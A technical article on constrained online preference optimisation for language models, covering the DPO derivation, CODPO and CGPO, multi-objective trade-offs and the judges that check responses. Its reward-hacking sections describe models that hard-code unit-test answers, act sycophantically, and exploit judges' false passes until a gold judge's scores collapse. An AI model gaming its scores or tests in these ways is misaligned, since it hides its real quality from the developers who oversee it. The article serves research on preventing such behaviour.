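# Constrained online preference optimisation for training language models on several objectives

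## Preference optimisation, and what online sampling and constraints add

Constrained online preference optimisation trains a language model to give better responses while meeting fixed requirements. Developers use it in the last stage of development, when they turn a model that has already learned from a large body of text into an assistant. The model writes several responses to a prompt, a program or another model compares them, and an update makes the better response more likely and the worse one less likely. The method is "online" because the current version of the model writes the responses during training, instead of developers taking them from a stored collection. It is "constrained" because responses must also meet the requirements. For example, a response with a wrong answer should not be preferred because it is polished. The method builds on an older one, direct preference optimisation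 (DPO), which supplies most of the mathematics.

### Policies, rewards and pairwise choices

For any prompt $x$, a language model gives each possible response $y$ a probability, $\pi(y \mid x)$. Researchers call this distribution the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. The model writes a response token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one), so $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens and is tiny for all but the shortest responses. The formulas below depend on how two such probabilities compare.

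Training starts from a model that already follows instructions fairly well, usually because developers fine-tuned it on good sample responses. They keep a frozen copy of that model, the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and measure how far the trained model drifts from it.

The raw material is human judgement, and it is often easier to collect a choice between two responses than an expert's model answer. So the data come as preference pairs, each with a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$. To turn choices into numbers, most researchers use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every response has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a person preferring one response to another depends on the two rewards like this:

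$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)} + e^{r(x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Under the Bradley-Terry model, two responses with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has about a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 3 has about a 95% chance. These probabilities depend only on the gap between the rewards, so adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt doesn't change them. The derivation of DPO depends on this.

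A reward model is an estimate of that hidden reward. It is typically a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single score, and developers fit it so that its score gaps predict the recorded choices. In the standard recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they then adjust the policy to earn high scores without straying too far from where it began:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

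The first term is the average reward of the responses the policy generates. The second is a penalty on the KL divergence, which is the average of $\log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ over those responses. The divergence is zero when the two policies agree, and it grows as the policy gives more probability to responses that are unlikely under the reference policy. The penalty is used because the reward model is accurate only on the kind of text it was trained on, and because an unrestrained policy tends to collapse onto a few high-scoring responses. The coefficient $\beta$ controls how strong the penalty is.

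### Deriving the DPO loss

RLHF requires training a separate reward model and then running reinforcement learning, which takes a lot of compute and is often unstable. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) avoids both steps by solving the objective above exactly.

For a single prompt, the objective is the policy's average of $r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into a minimisation of the average of $\log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta} r(x,y)$. Now define a new distribution:

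$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $Z(x)$ is the normaliser that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In terms of $\pi^*$, the quantity to minimise is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. Only the KL term depends on $\pi$. It is never negative, and it is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. The optimal policy is therefore $\pi^*$, which is the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescaled.

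This closed form is not much use directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every response the model could possibly write. Rafailov and colleagues read the equation backwards instead. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The awkward term $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same for every response to a given prompt. Bradley–Terry uses only the gap between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term cancels. Write $h_\pi(y)$ for the log-ratio $\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$ of a response under a policy $\pi$. Then:

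$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(\beta\, h_{\pi^*}(y_w) - \beta\, h_{\pi^*}(y_l)\big)$$

The reward has vanished from the formula, and an unknown optimal policy stands in its place. The last step is to put the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ there, with $\theta$ for its parameters, and fit it to the recorded choices in the same way one would fit a reward model. That gives the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l)}\, \log \sigma\big(\beta\, h_{\pi_\theta}(y_w) - \beta\, h_{\pi_\theta}(y_l)\big)$$

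### One pair by hand, and what $\beta$ does

Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and, partway through training, the log-ratio of the preferred response in some pair is $+2$, meaning that the policy gives it about 7.4 times the probability the reference policy does. The log-ratio of the rejected response is $-3$, so its probability is about a twentieth of what it was under the reference policy. The margin inside the brackets is $0.1 \times (2 - (-3)) = 0.5$. Then $\sigma(0.5) \approx 0.622$, and the loss is $-\log 0.622 \approx 0.474$. This is lower than the loss at the start of training, when both log-ratios are zero and the loss on every pair is $\log 2 \approx 0.693$.

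Each gradient step on the loss raises the log-probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$, with a weight proportional to $\sigma(-\text{margin})$. That factor is 0.5 at the start and about 0.38 for the pair above. For a pair in the wrong order with a margin of $-0.5$, it would be about 0.62. Pairs that the policy still gets wrong therefore receive larger corrections. Rafailov and colleagues tried a version without the weighting, and on summarisation prompts the model repeated one word over and over.

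In the DPO loss, $\beta$ controls how strongly the policy is held to the reference policy, without a separate KL term. Suppose the reference policy finds two responses equally likely and their rewards differ by 1. The closed-form optimal policy picks the better one 73% of the time with $\beta = 1$, and more than 99.99% of the time with $\beta = 0.1$. A small $\beta$ therefore lets modest differences in reward move the policy a long way. With a larger $\beta$, the loss on a correctly ranked pair becomes small after less movement from the reference. With $\beta = 0.5$, the log-ratios of $+2$ and $-3$ would give a margin of 2.5 and a loss of only 0.079, so further training on that pair would change the policy little. Rafailov and colleagues used $\beta = 0.1$ by default and 0.5 for summarisation.

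The loss measures movement away from the reference policy, not which response the policy now favours. Suppose that the reference policy made the rejected response $e^8$ times likelier than the preferred one, or about 3,000 times. After the changes in the worked example, the rejected response is still about 20 times likelier, yet the loss is the same 0.474. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyses this case and concludes that DPO and RLHF pursue the same objective only if the reference policy is not too badly wrong to begin with. However, the algebra above holds whatever the reference policy prefers, and the paper acknowledges that the RLHF optimum also favours the rejected response in its problem case. The paper therefore seems to overstate the difference between the two methods. Still, a falling DPO loss does not prove that the policy has come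 to favour the responses people chose.

### Stored pairs and fresh ones

DPO as first proposed is offline. Developers sample two responses per prompt from the reference policy, ask people which they prefer, and train on the resulting fixed dataset. In practice they often reuse a public dataset, whose responses may come from a different model. Either way, the pairs stay the same as the policy changes. After a few thousand updates, the policy may no longer write anything like the rejected responses in the data, and the data don't cover any mistakes it has learned since.

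Online training closes that gap by sampling and labelling new responses from the current policy at every step. The loss does not change, because its formula does not depend on how the responses were produced. In *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) presented one of the first online versions of DPO, in which a second language model chose between two new responses at each step.

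Training can also fall between fully online and offline. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes this range by $s$, the number of training updates between refreshes of the sampling model. Fully online training has $s = 1$, while offline training never refreshes the model, so $s$ is infinite. The experiments also included what the paper calls semi-online training, with $s$ at 5, 10 or 100. Developers can separately choose whether to freeze the reference policy or refresh it along with the sampling model. If they refresh it, the log-ratios in the loss measure drift since the last refresh rather than since the start of training.

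Newly sampled responses need new labels, and people are too slow and expensive to provide them at every step, so a reward model or another language model has to do the labelling. The policy is therefore trained at every update against an automatic scorer that makes errors.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising a measured score without improving what its designers wanted it to measure, or while damaging it. In the standard toy example, which *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) repeats, an agent in a racing game spins in circles collecting points and never finishes the race. In the same paper's example for language models, a model's code passes the unit tests because the model has written the expected answers into it.

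*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes reward hacking using two functions, the true objective $r^*(x,y)$, which nobody can observe, and the proxy $\tilde r(x,y)$, which training uses. Under the paper's stricter definition, hacking occurs when training shifts probability towards responses that score well on $\tilde r$ while $r^*$ gets worse. In chat models, the usual symptoms are padding and sycophancy, meaning agreement with whatever the user seems to believe. People reward thoroughness and courtesy, and a reward model learns to treat length and deference as signs of these qualities, although the signs are easier to produce than the qualities themselves.

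Wang and colleagues attribute the problem to compressing truthfulness, tone, safety and other qualities into a single score. Very different responses, such as a valid proof and a convincing fake, can then score the same. A KL penalty limits how far the policy can move towards the fake, but it does not correct the score. Offline training is also affected, because stored labels are a proxy too.

### More than one objective

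Even if each quality could be scored perfectly, we would still have to decide how to combine the scores. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, list helpfulness, harmlessness, faithfulness and conciseness as qualities that users want together but that often conflict. Multi-objective optimisation provides the usual terms for such conflicts. One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy dominates it, and the Pareto front is the set of outcomes that Pareto-optimal policies reach.

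*Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) uses informativeness and conciseness as an example of conflicting objectives. Suppose policy A scores 8 out of 10 for informativeness and 3 for conciseness, B scores 6 and 6, and C scores 5 and 5. B dominates C, so there is no reason to keep C. Neither A nor B dominates the other, so both lie on the Pareto front if these are the only candidates. Choosing between them requires a decision about what the assistant is for, which can't be derived mathematically.

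The common shortcut is to add up the scores for each objective using fixed weights. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) objects that people's objectives have no natural conversion into a single scale. Xu, Helenowski and colleagues (2024), in *The Perfect Blend*, consider a mix of 90% helpfulness and 10% harmlessness. This may work well in ordinary conversation, but it can fail when someone asks for bomb-making instructions. If a full answer scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, and a refusal scores 0.1 and 1, the full answer gets a weighted total of 0.81 and the refusal gets 0.19.

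Some qualities are also poorly suited to a preference score. Xu and colleagues at Meta report that reward models can give high scores to wrong solutions of maths problems and to needless refusals of harmless questions. Preference data can have the same fault. *When Scores Conflict with Preferences* (Liu and Yan, 2026) counts how often the preferred response in a pair does worse on a separate criterion. In HelpSteer2, a public preference dataset, the preferred response was the longer one in 57% of pairs, which is close to chance. But in pairs built from model-written answers to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the preferred answer was the wrong one 71% of the time. In a safety dataset used as a control, the pairs that agreed with the criterion outweighed those that went against it.

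A constraint instead makes correctness a requirement, so charm can't make up for a wrong answer. The policy maximises expected reward subject to a condition on its responses, which is commonly stated in one of two ways. Xu and colleagues require every response to satisfy every constraint, and they use judges, each a program or a language model, to pass or fail each response. Wei, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning*, point out that a condition on every possible response is hard to train for, and that many researchers settle for a limit on the average cost. An average limit is looser, since many harmless responses can offset an occasional bad one.

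The name Constrained Online DPO, or CODPO, comes from *The Perfect Blend*, which Xu and colleagues released at the end of September 2024. The method is one of three update rules in their framework, Constrained Generative Policy Optimization (CGPO), and applies a slightly modified DPO loss to pairs of newly sampled responses that the judges have already sorted. Abbreviations in this field are inconsistent. Liu and Yan's CoDPO, short for Conflict-aware DPO, is a different method that trains on fixed pairs. Yang and colleagues use "CPO" for a specific method, while Wei and colleagues use it for the general problem of maximising reward under a limit on average cost.

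## Deciding what to maximise and what to require

A developer who has a reward model for helpfulness and a judge for safety still has to define the best policy. The two measurements can be combined in a weighted sum, or one can be constrained, either for every response or on average. These choices lead to different policies even when there is only one prompt and two possible replies.

### One prompt under each objective

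Suppose the safe reply has a reward of 0.6 and the unsafe reply 0.9. Let the cost $c(x,y)$ be 1 for a reply that violates a requirement and 0 otherwise. We can ignore the KL term for now.

A weighted sum charges a fixed price $\lambda$ for each violation:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y) - \lambda\, c(x,y)\big]$$

The unsafe reply is then worth $0.9 - \lambda$, so it wins whenever $\lambda$ is below 0.3. Above 0.3 the safe reply wins, and at 0.3 the two tie. The crossover point depends on the prompt. If the unsafe reply to another prompt leads by 0.5 before the penalty, setting $\lambda$ to 0.4 prevents the violation on the first prompt but not on the second. A very high penalty works as a ban if the safety test is a reliable pass or fail, but if the safety measurement is graded or noisy, it makes the policy give up a lot of helpfulness for small improvements in measured safety.

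Xu and colleagues instead start from a rule for every response. In CGPO, each requirement $k$ has a set $\Sigma_k$ of prompt–response pairs that satisfy it, and the feasible set is the intersection of all of them:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \Pr\big((x,y) \in \Sigma\big) = 1, \quad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \mathrm{KL}_{\max}, \qquad \Sigma = \Sigma_1 \cap \dots \cap \Sigma_M$$

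A response that meets only nine of the ten requirements is outside $\Sigma$. The KL divergence is capped rather than penalised. In the example, the only permitted policy always gives the safe reply and scores 0.6.

An average limit applies to expected costs instead:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c_i(x,y)] \le d_i \;\text{ for each cost } i$$

This is the standard form in constrained reinforcement learning. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) applied it to simulated robots. If at most 10% of replies may be unsafe, the best policy gives the unsafe reply exactly 10% of the time, and its average reward is $0.9 \times 0.6 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.63$.

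| Objective | Best policy | Average reward | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, $\lambda < 0.3$ | always unsafe | 0.90 | 100% |
| Weighted sum, $\lambda > 0.3$ | always safe | 0.60 | 0% |
| Rule for every response | always safe | 0.60 | 0% |
| Average limit of 10% | 90% safe, 10% unsafe | 0.63 | 10% |

The average limit thus raises reward by 0.03, but one reply in ten is a violation. That may be a good trade if a violation means an overlong answer, but not if it means instructions for a weapon. The limit also applies to all the prompts together, so the best policy produces unsafe replies where they add the most reward. Suppose the unsafe reply's reward is higher by 0.3 on half of the prompts and by 0.6 on the other half. The full 10% of unsafe replies then occurs on the prompts with the larger difference, where one reply in five is unsafe.

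### Graded costs can cancel out

With a cost of 0 or 1, an average limit at least bounds the share of bad responses. Many safety systems use a graded cost, which is negative for safe responses and positive for unsafe ones, and then even that bound disappears. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, give the example of two responses with costs of −10 and +5. The average is −2.5, which meets a limit of zero, although one of the two responses is unsafe. They call this "safety compensation". Their method, RePO, sets negative costs to zero before averaging:

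$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y) - \lambda \max\{c(x,y),\, 0\}\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The two responses now have an average cost of 2.5, and a very safe response can no longer offset an unsafe one. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) instead averages first and then sets a negative result to zero, so its method would apply no penalty in this example. The paper justifies this order by arguing that enforcing safety on each sample is brittle, because it means optimising against the worst case.

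Peng and colleagues compared RePO with Safe RLHF, an earlier method that limits the average cost. Starting from the small model Llama 3.2 3B, Safe RLHF reached an average cost of −6.92, well within the limit, but about 23% of its responses were still unsafe, compared with about 9% for RePO. These percentages come from the cost model used in training, but GPT-4 also rated more of RePO's responses safe (69%, compared with 46% for Safe RLHF). RePO also reached a lower average cost, −12.43, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from no longer letting safe responses offset unsafe ones and how much came from stronger pressure towards safety overall.

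*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) points out that Safe RLHF also has no formal guarantee of meeting the average limit, and proposes a method that guarantees this with a chosen probability.

### CGPO's pass indicator

To train towards the rule for every response, Xu and colleagues fold it into the reward:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y) \cdot \mathbf{1}[(x,y) \in \Sigma]\big]$$

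The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the response passes every judge and 0 otherwise. The calibrated reward $R = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,\bar y)\big)$ estimates the probability that the new response $y$ is better than $\bar y$, a baseline response to the same prompt.

The calibration matters because raw reward scores can be negative. In one of the paper's examples, a careful answer to a question about little-known lethal dangers scored −0.44. If the indicator multiplied raw scores, that answer would score −0.44 even after passing the judges, below the 0 given to a failed response. With the calibrated reward, a response that passes always scores above one that fails.

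The objective can also be read as a weighted sum in which the penalty for each violation equals the reward the response would otherwise have received, since $R \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{pass}] = R - R \cdot \mathbf{1}[\text{fail}]$. If the rewards in the two-reply example are calibrated, the penalty for the unsafe reply is 0.9, three times what is needed to rule it out.

This works when the policy can control whether its response passes, but often it can't. For example, a model can't guarantee a right answer to a hard maths problem it chooses to attempt. Suppose an ambitious approach earns 0.9 when it passes but passes only half the time, while a cautious approach earns 0.4 and always passes. The ambitious approach averages 0.45 under the indicator objective and the cautious one 0.4, so the best policy is ambitious, and half of its responses break the rule. The original constraint would have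 permitted only the cautious approach.

Xu and colleagues prove that the violation rate falls towards zero during training, but they assume that the best policy under the indicator objective passes with probability 1, which excludes cases like this one. The theorem also concerns CGPO's policy-gradient update rule, not CODPO.

One remedy is to score failures below zero. If a failure scores $-\kappa$, the ambitious approach is worth $0.45 - 0.5\kappa$, and the cautious one is worth more once $\kappa$ is above 0.1. Rarer failures need a larger penalty because it applies less often. If the ambitious approach passed 90% of the time, $\kappa$ would have to be above 4.1, and at 99% it would have to be above 49.

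*ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) derives a general penalty for agents that should avoid unsafe end states. The penalty is larger when the agent's choice of policy has less effect on its chance of reaching one. In the paper's experiments in a small grid world with lava, where a random move replaced the agent's own a quarter of the time, large penalties slowed learning. Even a sufficient penalty only minimises the chance of reaching an unsafe state, so no penalty will bring the violation rate to zero if every available policy sometimes reaches one.

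### What weights can and cannot reach

In the two-reply example, no penalty weight $\lambda$ makes the 10% mixture the only optimal policy. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) proves that a large enough weight makes every optimal policy meet a limit on an average, but such a policy may earn less than the limit allows. With any $\lambda$ above 0.3 in the example, the optimal policy never violates, so it meets the 10% limit but earns 0.60 instead of the mixture's 0.63.

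If the set of average scores that the available policies can achieve is convex, every point on the Pareto front maximises some weighted sum of those scores with non-negative weights. A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Without convexity, some points on the front may not maximise any such sum. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows that for finite decision problems the set is convex if policies may randomise, so varying the weights can reach the whole front. It may not reach all of it if each policy must always make the same choice in the same situation.

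Suppose three replies score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4) on two objectives. With weights $w$ and $1-w$, the better of the two one-sided replies has a weighted score of at least 0.5, while the compromise scores 0.4. No weights make the compromise the best choice, although neither of the other replies dominates it. *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (2026) has a similar case, in which weights find only two of three fixed decision rules. But if the policy may choose between the one-sided replies with equal probability, its average scores are (0.5, 0.5). This dominates the compromise, so the compromise is no longer on the front and optimising a weighted sum does not miss any optimal trade-off.

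The claim that weighted sums can't cover the Pareto front is often too strong for language models, because they randomise their replies. *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (Agnihotri, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2025) argues against weighted sums using a toy problem, which compares them with a constrained solution that has one fixed answer per input. A better objection is that each user gets a single reply, not an average over replies. A developer may reasonably prefer a compromise every time to a random choice between extremes, and no weighting of average scores expresses that preference. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) also warns that linear weights can't always express what a user wants.

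Even on a convex set, weights may fail to select the point a developer wants. Qiu and colleagues consider two actions with scores of (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2). Every mixture of the two is worth 0.5 under equal weights, and one of the pure actions scores highest under any other weights. The front is a straight edge whose points all tie under a single weighting, just as every mixture of the safe and unsafe replies tied at $\lambda = 0.3$. Such mixtures are common solutions to problems with several objectives. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that with $K$ objectives, an optimal policy can be a mixture of up to $K$ deterministic ones.

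In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) describe an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible in a third place. They conclude that no fixed weighting of the rewards produces the right policy. Strictly, equal weights do make that policy optimal, along with every other policy.

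Qiu and colleagues favour Tchebycheff scalarisation, which minimises the largest weighted shortfall of any objective from its best achievable score. In their two-action example, equal weights select (0.5, 0.5), and weights of 2/3 and 1/3 select (0.6, 0.4).

A KL penalty also breaks the ties. The closed-form optimum from the derivation of DPO still applies, with $r - \lambda c$ in place of $r$. If the reference policy finds the safe and unsafe replies equally likely and $\beta = 0.1$, the odds of an unsafe reply are $e^{(0.3 - \lambda)/0.1}$ to 1. Setting $\lambda$ to 0.3 then gives 50% unsafe replies, 0.52 gives 10%, and 0.99 gives 0.1%. With the KL penalty, a fixed weight can produce the 10% mixture if the developer can find the right value, but no finite weight gives exactly zero unsafe replies.

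### Requirements that cannot all be met

Some sets of requirements are contradictory. To create training prompts, Xu and colleagues randomly combined up to three formatting instructions from a list that included writing entirely in lowercase and writing entirely in capitals, and no response can do both. They then had two Llama models answer each prompt and discarded the prompts where neither response complied. This would remove contradictory prompts, but it also removes satisfiable prompts that were too hard for those models.

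If no response to a prompt passes, a requirement that every response pass cannot be met. The indicator objective scores all responses to that prompt zero and so doesn't rank them, whereas a weighted sum still does. A limit on the average may still be met, because good behaviour on other prompts can offset the failures.

The rule can also conflict with the KL cap. Suppose the reference policy passes on some prompt with probability $p$. The nearest policy that always passes keeps only the passing responses and rescales their probabilities, and its KL divergence from the reference is $-\log p$. That is 0.69 if the reference passes half the time and 4.6 if it passes 1% of the time. If the average of $-\log p$ over the prompts exceeds $\mathrm{KL}_{\max}$, no policy satisfies both the rule and the cap. So it makes sense that Xu and colleagues allow more drift for maths, coding and instruction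 following, where finding a correct response can take a lot of searching, than for general chat.

Average limits have their own feasibility condition. The usual algorithms, which adjust a penalty until the policy meets the limit, assume that some policy can satisfy every limit with room to spare. This is Slater's condition, and Calvo-Fullana and colleagues assume a version of it. A rule for every response, rewritten as an average limit, requires a violation rate of at most zero. No policy can satisfy that with room to spare, since a rate can't be negative. Peng and colleagues warn that the theory behind those algorithms is therefore likely to fail for strict rules. In the KL example, violations keep shrinking as $\lambda$ rises but don't reach zero at any finite value. A limit of 0.1% avoids this problem if some policy can achieve a rate below 0.1%.

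When requirements conflict, a developer can relax one of them or apply it to fewer prompts. For example, if one judge fails every refusal and another fails dangerous instructions, few replies to someone asking how to build a bomb can pass both. CGPO avoids this conflict by applying the refusal judge to general chat and the safety judge to prompts with harmful intent.

### Score or requirement?

Researchers disagree about how much constraints simplify the designer's job. Achiam and colleagues argue that stating a reward and constraints separately can be easier than designing one reward that produces all the desired behaviour. Nangue Tasse and colleagues reply that a cost function can be as hard to specify as a reward, and would rather find the right penalty automatically. For language models, how much constraints help depends largely on whether the requirement has a clear test.

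Xu and colleagues choose their constraints based on known weaknesses in the reward model. In one example, their reward model gave 4.75 to a wrong answer to an arithmetic problem and 4.59 to the correct one. Giving that score more weight would make the error worse, while comparing the final answer with the known solution would fix it. In a coding example, the model scored a hard-coded list of cube numbers above a short function that they label high quality. That function takes a square root where it needs a cube root, so it rejects 27. Unit tests would have caught the mistake, which makes code a good candidate for a requirement.

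A goal is better left as a score to maximise if more of it is always welcome and it has no natural pass mark, as with clarity or warmth. The same is true if the only available judge is unreliable. If a judge wrongly fails 5% of good responses, the policy cannot reach zero measured violations unless it learns to avoid whatever triggers the false alarms, which may be something users value.

For goals that have a pass mark, the choice between a strict rule and an average limit depends on how much harm a single failure does.

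## Building and testing the judges

For each requirement a developer sets, a judge has to check every response the policy samples during training. Xu and colleagues wrote programs for requirements that have an exact test and used language models for the rest. They call the collection a mixture of judges.

### Judges that are programs

For maths problems, the prompt tells the policy to end with its answer in a fixed form of words. The judge extracts the answer from the last sentence and compares it with the correct answer stored with the prompt. The coding judge extracts the code block from the response and runs it against stored unit tests, all of which it must pass. A third program uses string matching to check formatting instructions, such as writing two paragraphs or avoiding a forbidden word. Xu and colleagues report that this program can check over 30 types of instruction, although their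 synthetic training prompts use only 23.

These programs take little compute and give consistent results, but they test less than their names suggest. The maths judge doesn't check the working, so a lucky guess passes. The example coding problem from Xu and colleagues has three tests, and a program with a bug that those tests miss would pass. The formatting judge can count paragraphs but can't check whether they make sense, so the reward model is used for that.

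The programs also fail some correct responses, such as a maths solution whose last line isn't worded as required, or correct code in a badly formatted block. Xu and colleagues accept these false failures deliberately, because they expect the policy to get better at following instructions as it learns to avoid them. That seems fair when the prompt asked for the format, as their maths prompts do. But failing these responses makes the pass rate a poor measure of progress in maths. A policy that solves 60% of problems and formats 80% of its solutions correctly will pass 48% of the time, and it could raise that to 60% by improving only its formatting.

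### Judges that are language models

Refusals, factual errors and unsafe content are hard to detect by matching strings. For these, Xu and colleagues put the response into a template and prompt a language model for one of two words, such as "safe" or "unsafe". To avoid random sampling, they compare the probabilities that the model gives to the two words instead of letting it write its answer. The response fails if the failing word is more likely.

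Suppose the judge gives "safe" a probability of 0.48 and "unsafe" 0.52. Sampling the verdict would pass the response about half the time, while comparing the two probabilities always fails it. For a stricter judge, a developer could require a probability of at least 0.9 for "safe". Comparing probabilities removes the sampling noise but doesn't correct the judge's errors, so a judge that is wrong about a response will be wrong about it every time.

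The false refusal judge is a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters that Xu and colleagues fine-tuned to recognise refusals. It receives the response without the prompt, so it can't tell a needless refusal from a proper one. A refusal counts as false only because the developers apply the judge to prompts that deserve an answer. If they included a dangerous prompt by mistake, a correct refusal would count as false.

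For factuality, Xu and colleagues used the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 without further training. They prompted it with a template containing the question, a stored correct answer and the policy's response, and asked whether the response contained the information in the stored answer. They applied this judge only to trivia and school science questions, which have short known answers. Even on these questions, a response that names the right president but invents details about the election could pass.

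The safety judge is Llama Guard 2, an existing classifier that checks the response against a list of prohibited categories. Xu and colleagues added it because their safety reward model was not accurate enough by itself. They also list a style judge, which brings the total to seven, but don't explain how it works.

### One failure fails the response

In CGPO a response fails if any of its judges fails it. (The paper's pseudocode joins the verdicts with a logical OR, which would let a response through on a single pass, but the text is clear about the rule.)

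When a response must pass every judge, false failures add up. Suppose seven judges each wrongly fail 5% of good responses, and their errors are independent. A good response then passes all seven with probability $0.95^7 \approx 0.70$, so the judges reject about 30% of good responses. To keep the total at 5%, each judge would have to wrongly fail no more than about 0.7%. Real errors are seldom independent, and the total could range from 5%, if all seven judges wrongly failed the same responses, to 35%, if their errors never overlapped. CGPO reduces this loss by giving each type of prompt its own judges, so no response faces all seven. With two judges and the same independent 5% error rates, the loss is just under 10%.

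Losing 30% of good responses wastes computation and can also train the policy against good responses. CODPO takes the rejected half of each preference pair from the responses that fail, when there are any. Suppose the policy samples four good responses to a prompt and each has an independent 30% chance of a false failure. For about one in ten such prompts, the judges will fail the best response and pass the other three. The best response then becomes the rejected one, and the update makes it less likely.

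TRL, an open-source library for training language models, includes a judge that works this way, called `AllTrueJudge`. According to Hugging Face's *Judges*, a page of the library's documentation, it implements the mixture of judges from CGPO and returns 1 only if every judge inside it returns 1. It returns 0 if one of them fails the response, and −1 if a judge breaks down, for instance by giving an unreadable answer. Developers have to handle −1 themselves. Python treats it as true, so careless code would count a broken judge as a pass. Hugging Face's *Experimental*, another page of the documentation, warns that anything in this part of the library may change or disappear in any release.

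### False passes grow during training

A judge can also pass a response that should fail. The all-must-pass rule offers little protection against this, because CGPO's judges mostly check different things. If the maths judge passes a wrong answer, for example, the safety judge won't detect the error.

Training makes a type of response rarer if the judge wrongly fails it, but can make it more common if the judge wrongly passes it. Each new example then gives the policy another chance to be rewarded for that type of response. A weakness that affects one response in a thousand at the start of training can affect most of them by the end. An error rate measured on ordinary responses before training is therefore a poor guide to the error rate later on.

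Xu and colleagues compared training with and without their judges, and the judges clearly helped on maths and coding, where programs check the responses. Two 2026 studies of language-model judges had less reassuring results. Both trained policies with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several responses to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average, and neither tested CODPO.

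### Judges that reason before scoring

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) at Meta and Yale tested whether a judge gives a better training signal if it reasons before scoring. They used a strong model, gpt-oss-120b, as the "gold-standard" judge. It scored responses from 0 to 9, and they trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores. Some of these judges scored responses immediately, while others were trained on the gold judge's written reasoning and reasoned before scoring. The researchers then trained three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters against the small judges and used the gold judge to score the results.

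Every policy eventually got nearly the highest possible score from the judge that trained it. With non-reasoning judges, the gold judge's scores rose for a while and then collapsed. Larger judges delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it, and neither did a KL penalty. With reasoning judges, the gold judge's scores kept rising.

The judges' agreement with the gold judge before training did not predict any of these results. The table measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance, scaled so that 100 is perfect. A rubric lists what a good answer to a particular prompt should contain, and here the gold judge wrote the rubrics.

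| Judge used in training | Agreement with gold judge | Policies' final scores from gold judge |
|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning, 14B | 87.8 | Low |
| Non-reasoning, 14B, with rubrics | 89.7 | Low |
| Reasoning, 4B, not trained on gold judge's reasoning | 85.1 | Low |
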